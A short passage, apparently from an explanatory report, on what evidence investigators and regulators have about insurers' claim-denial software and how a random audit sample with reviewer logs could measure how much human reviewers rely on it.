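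Investigators can obtain stronger evidence. The Senate subcommittee obtained minutes and internal tests, and the health department's inspector general obtained individual requests that identified the contractor. Neither published how long reviewers spent on each case or how often their decisions differed from the software's. State insurance regulators can also examine claim files, but they often keep the details confidential.

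A random sample of denials, like the one needed to measure wrongful denials, could also provide much of this missing evidence. For each denial in the sample, the insurer would supply the software's output and a log of which records the reviewer opened and for how long. The insurer could keep its source code secret, and the regulator could publish the totals without naming any patients.
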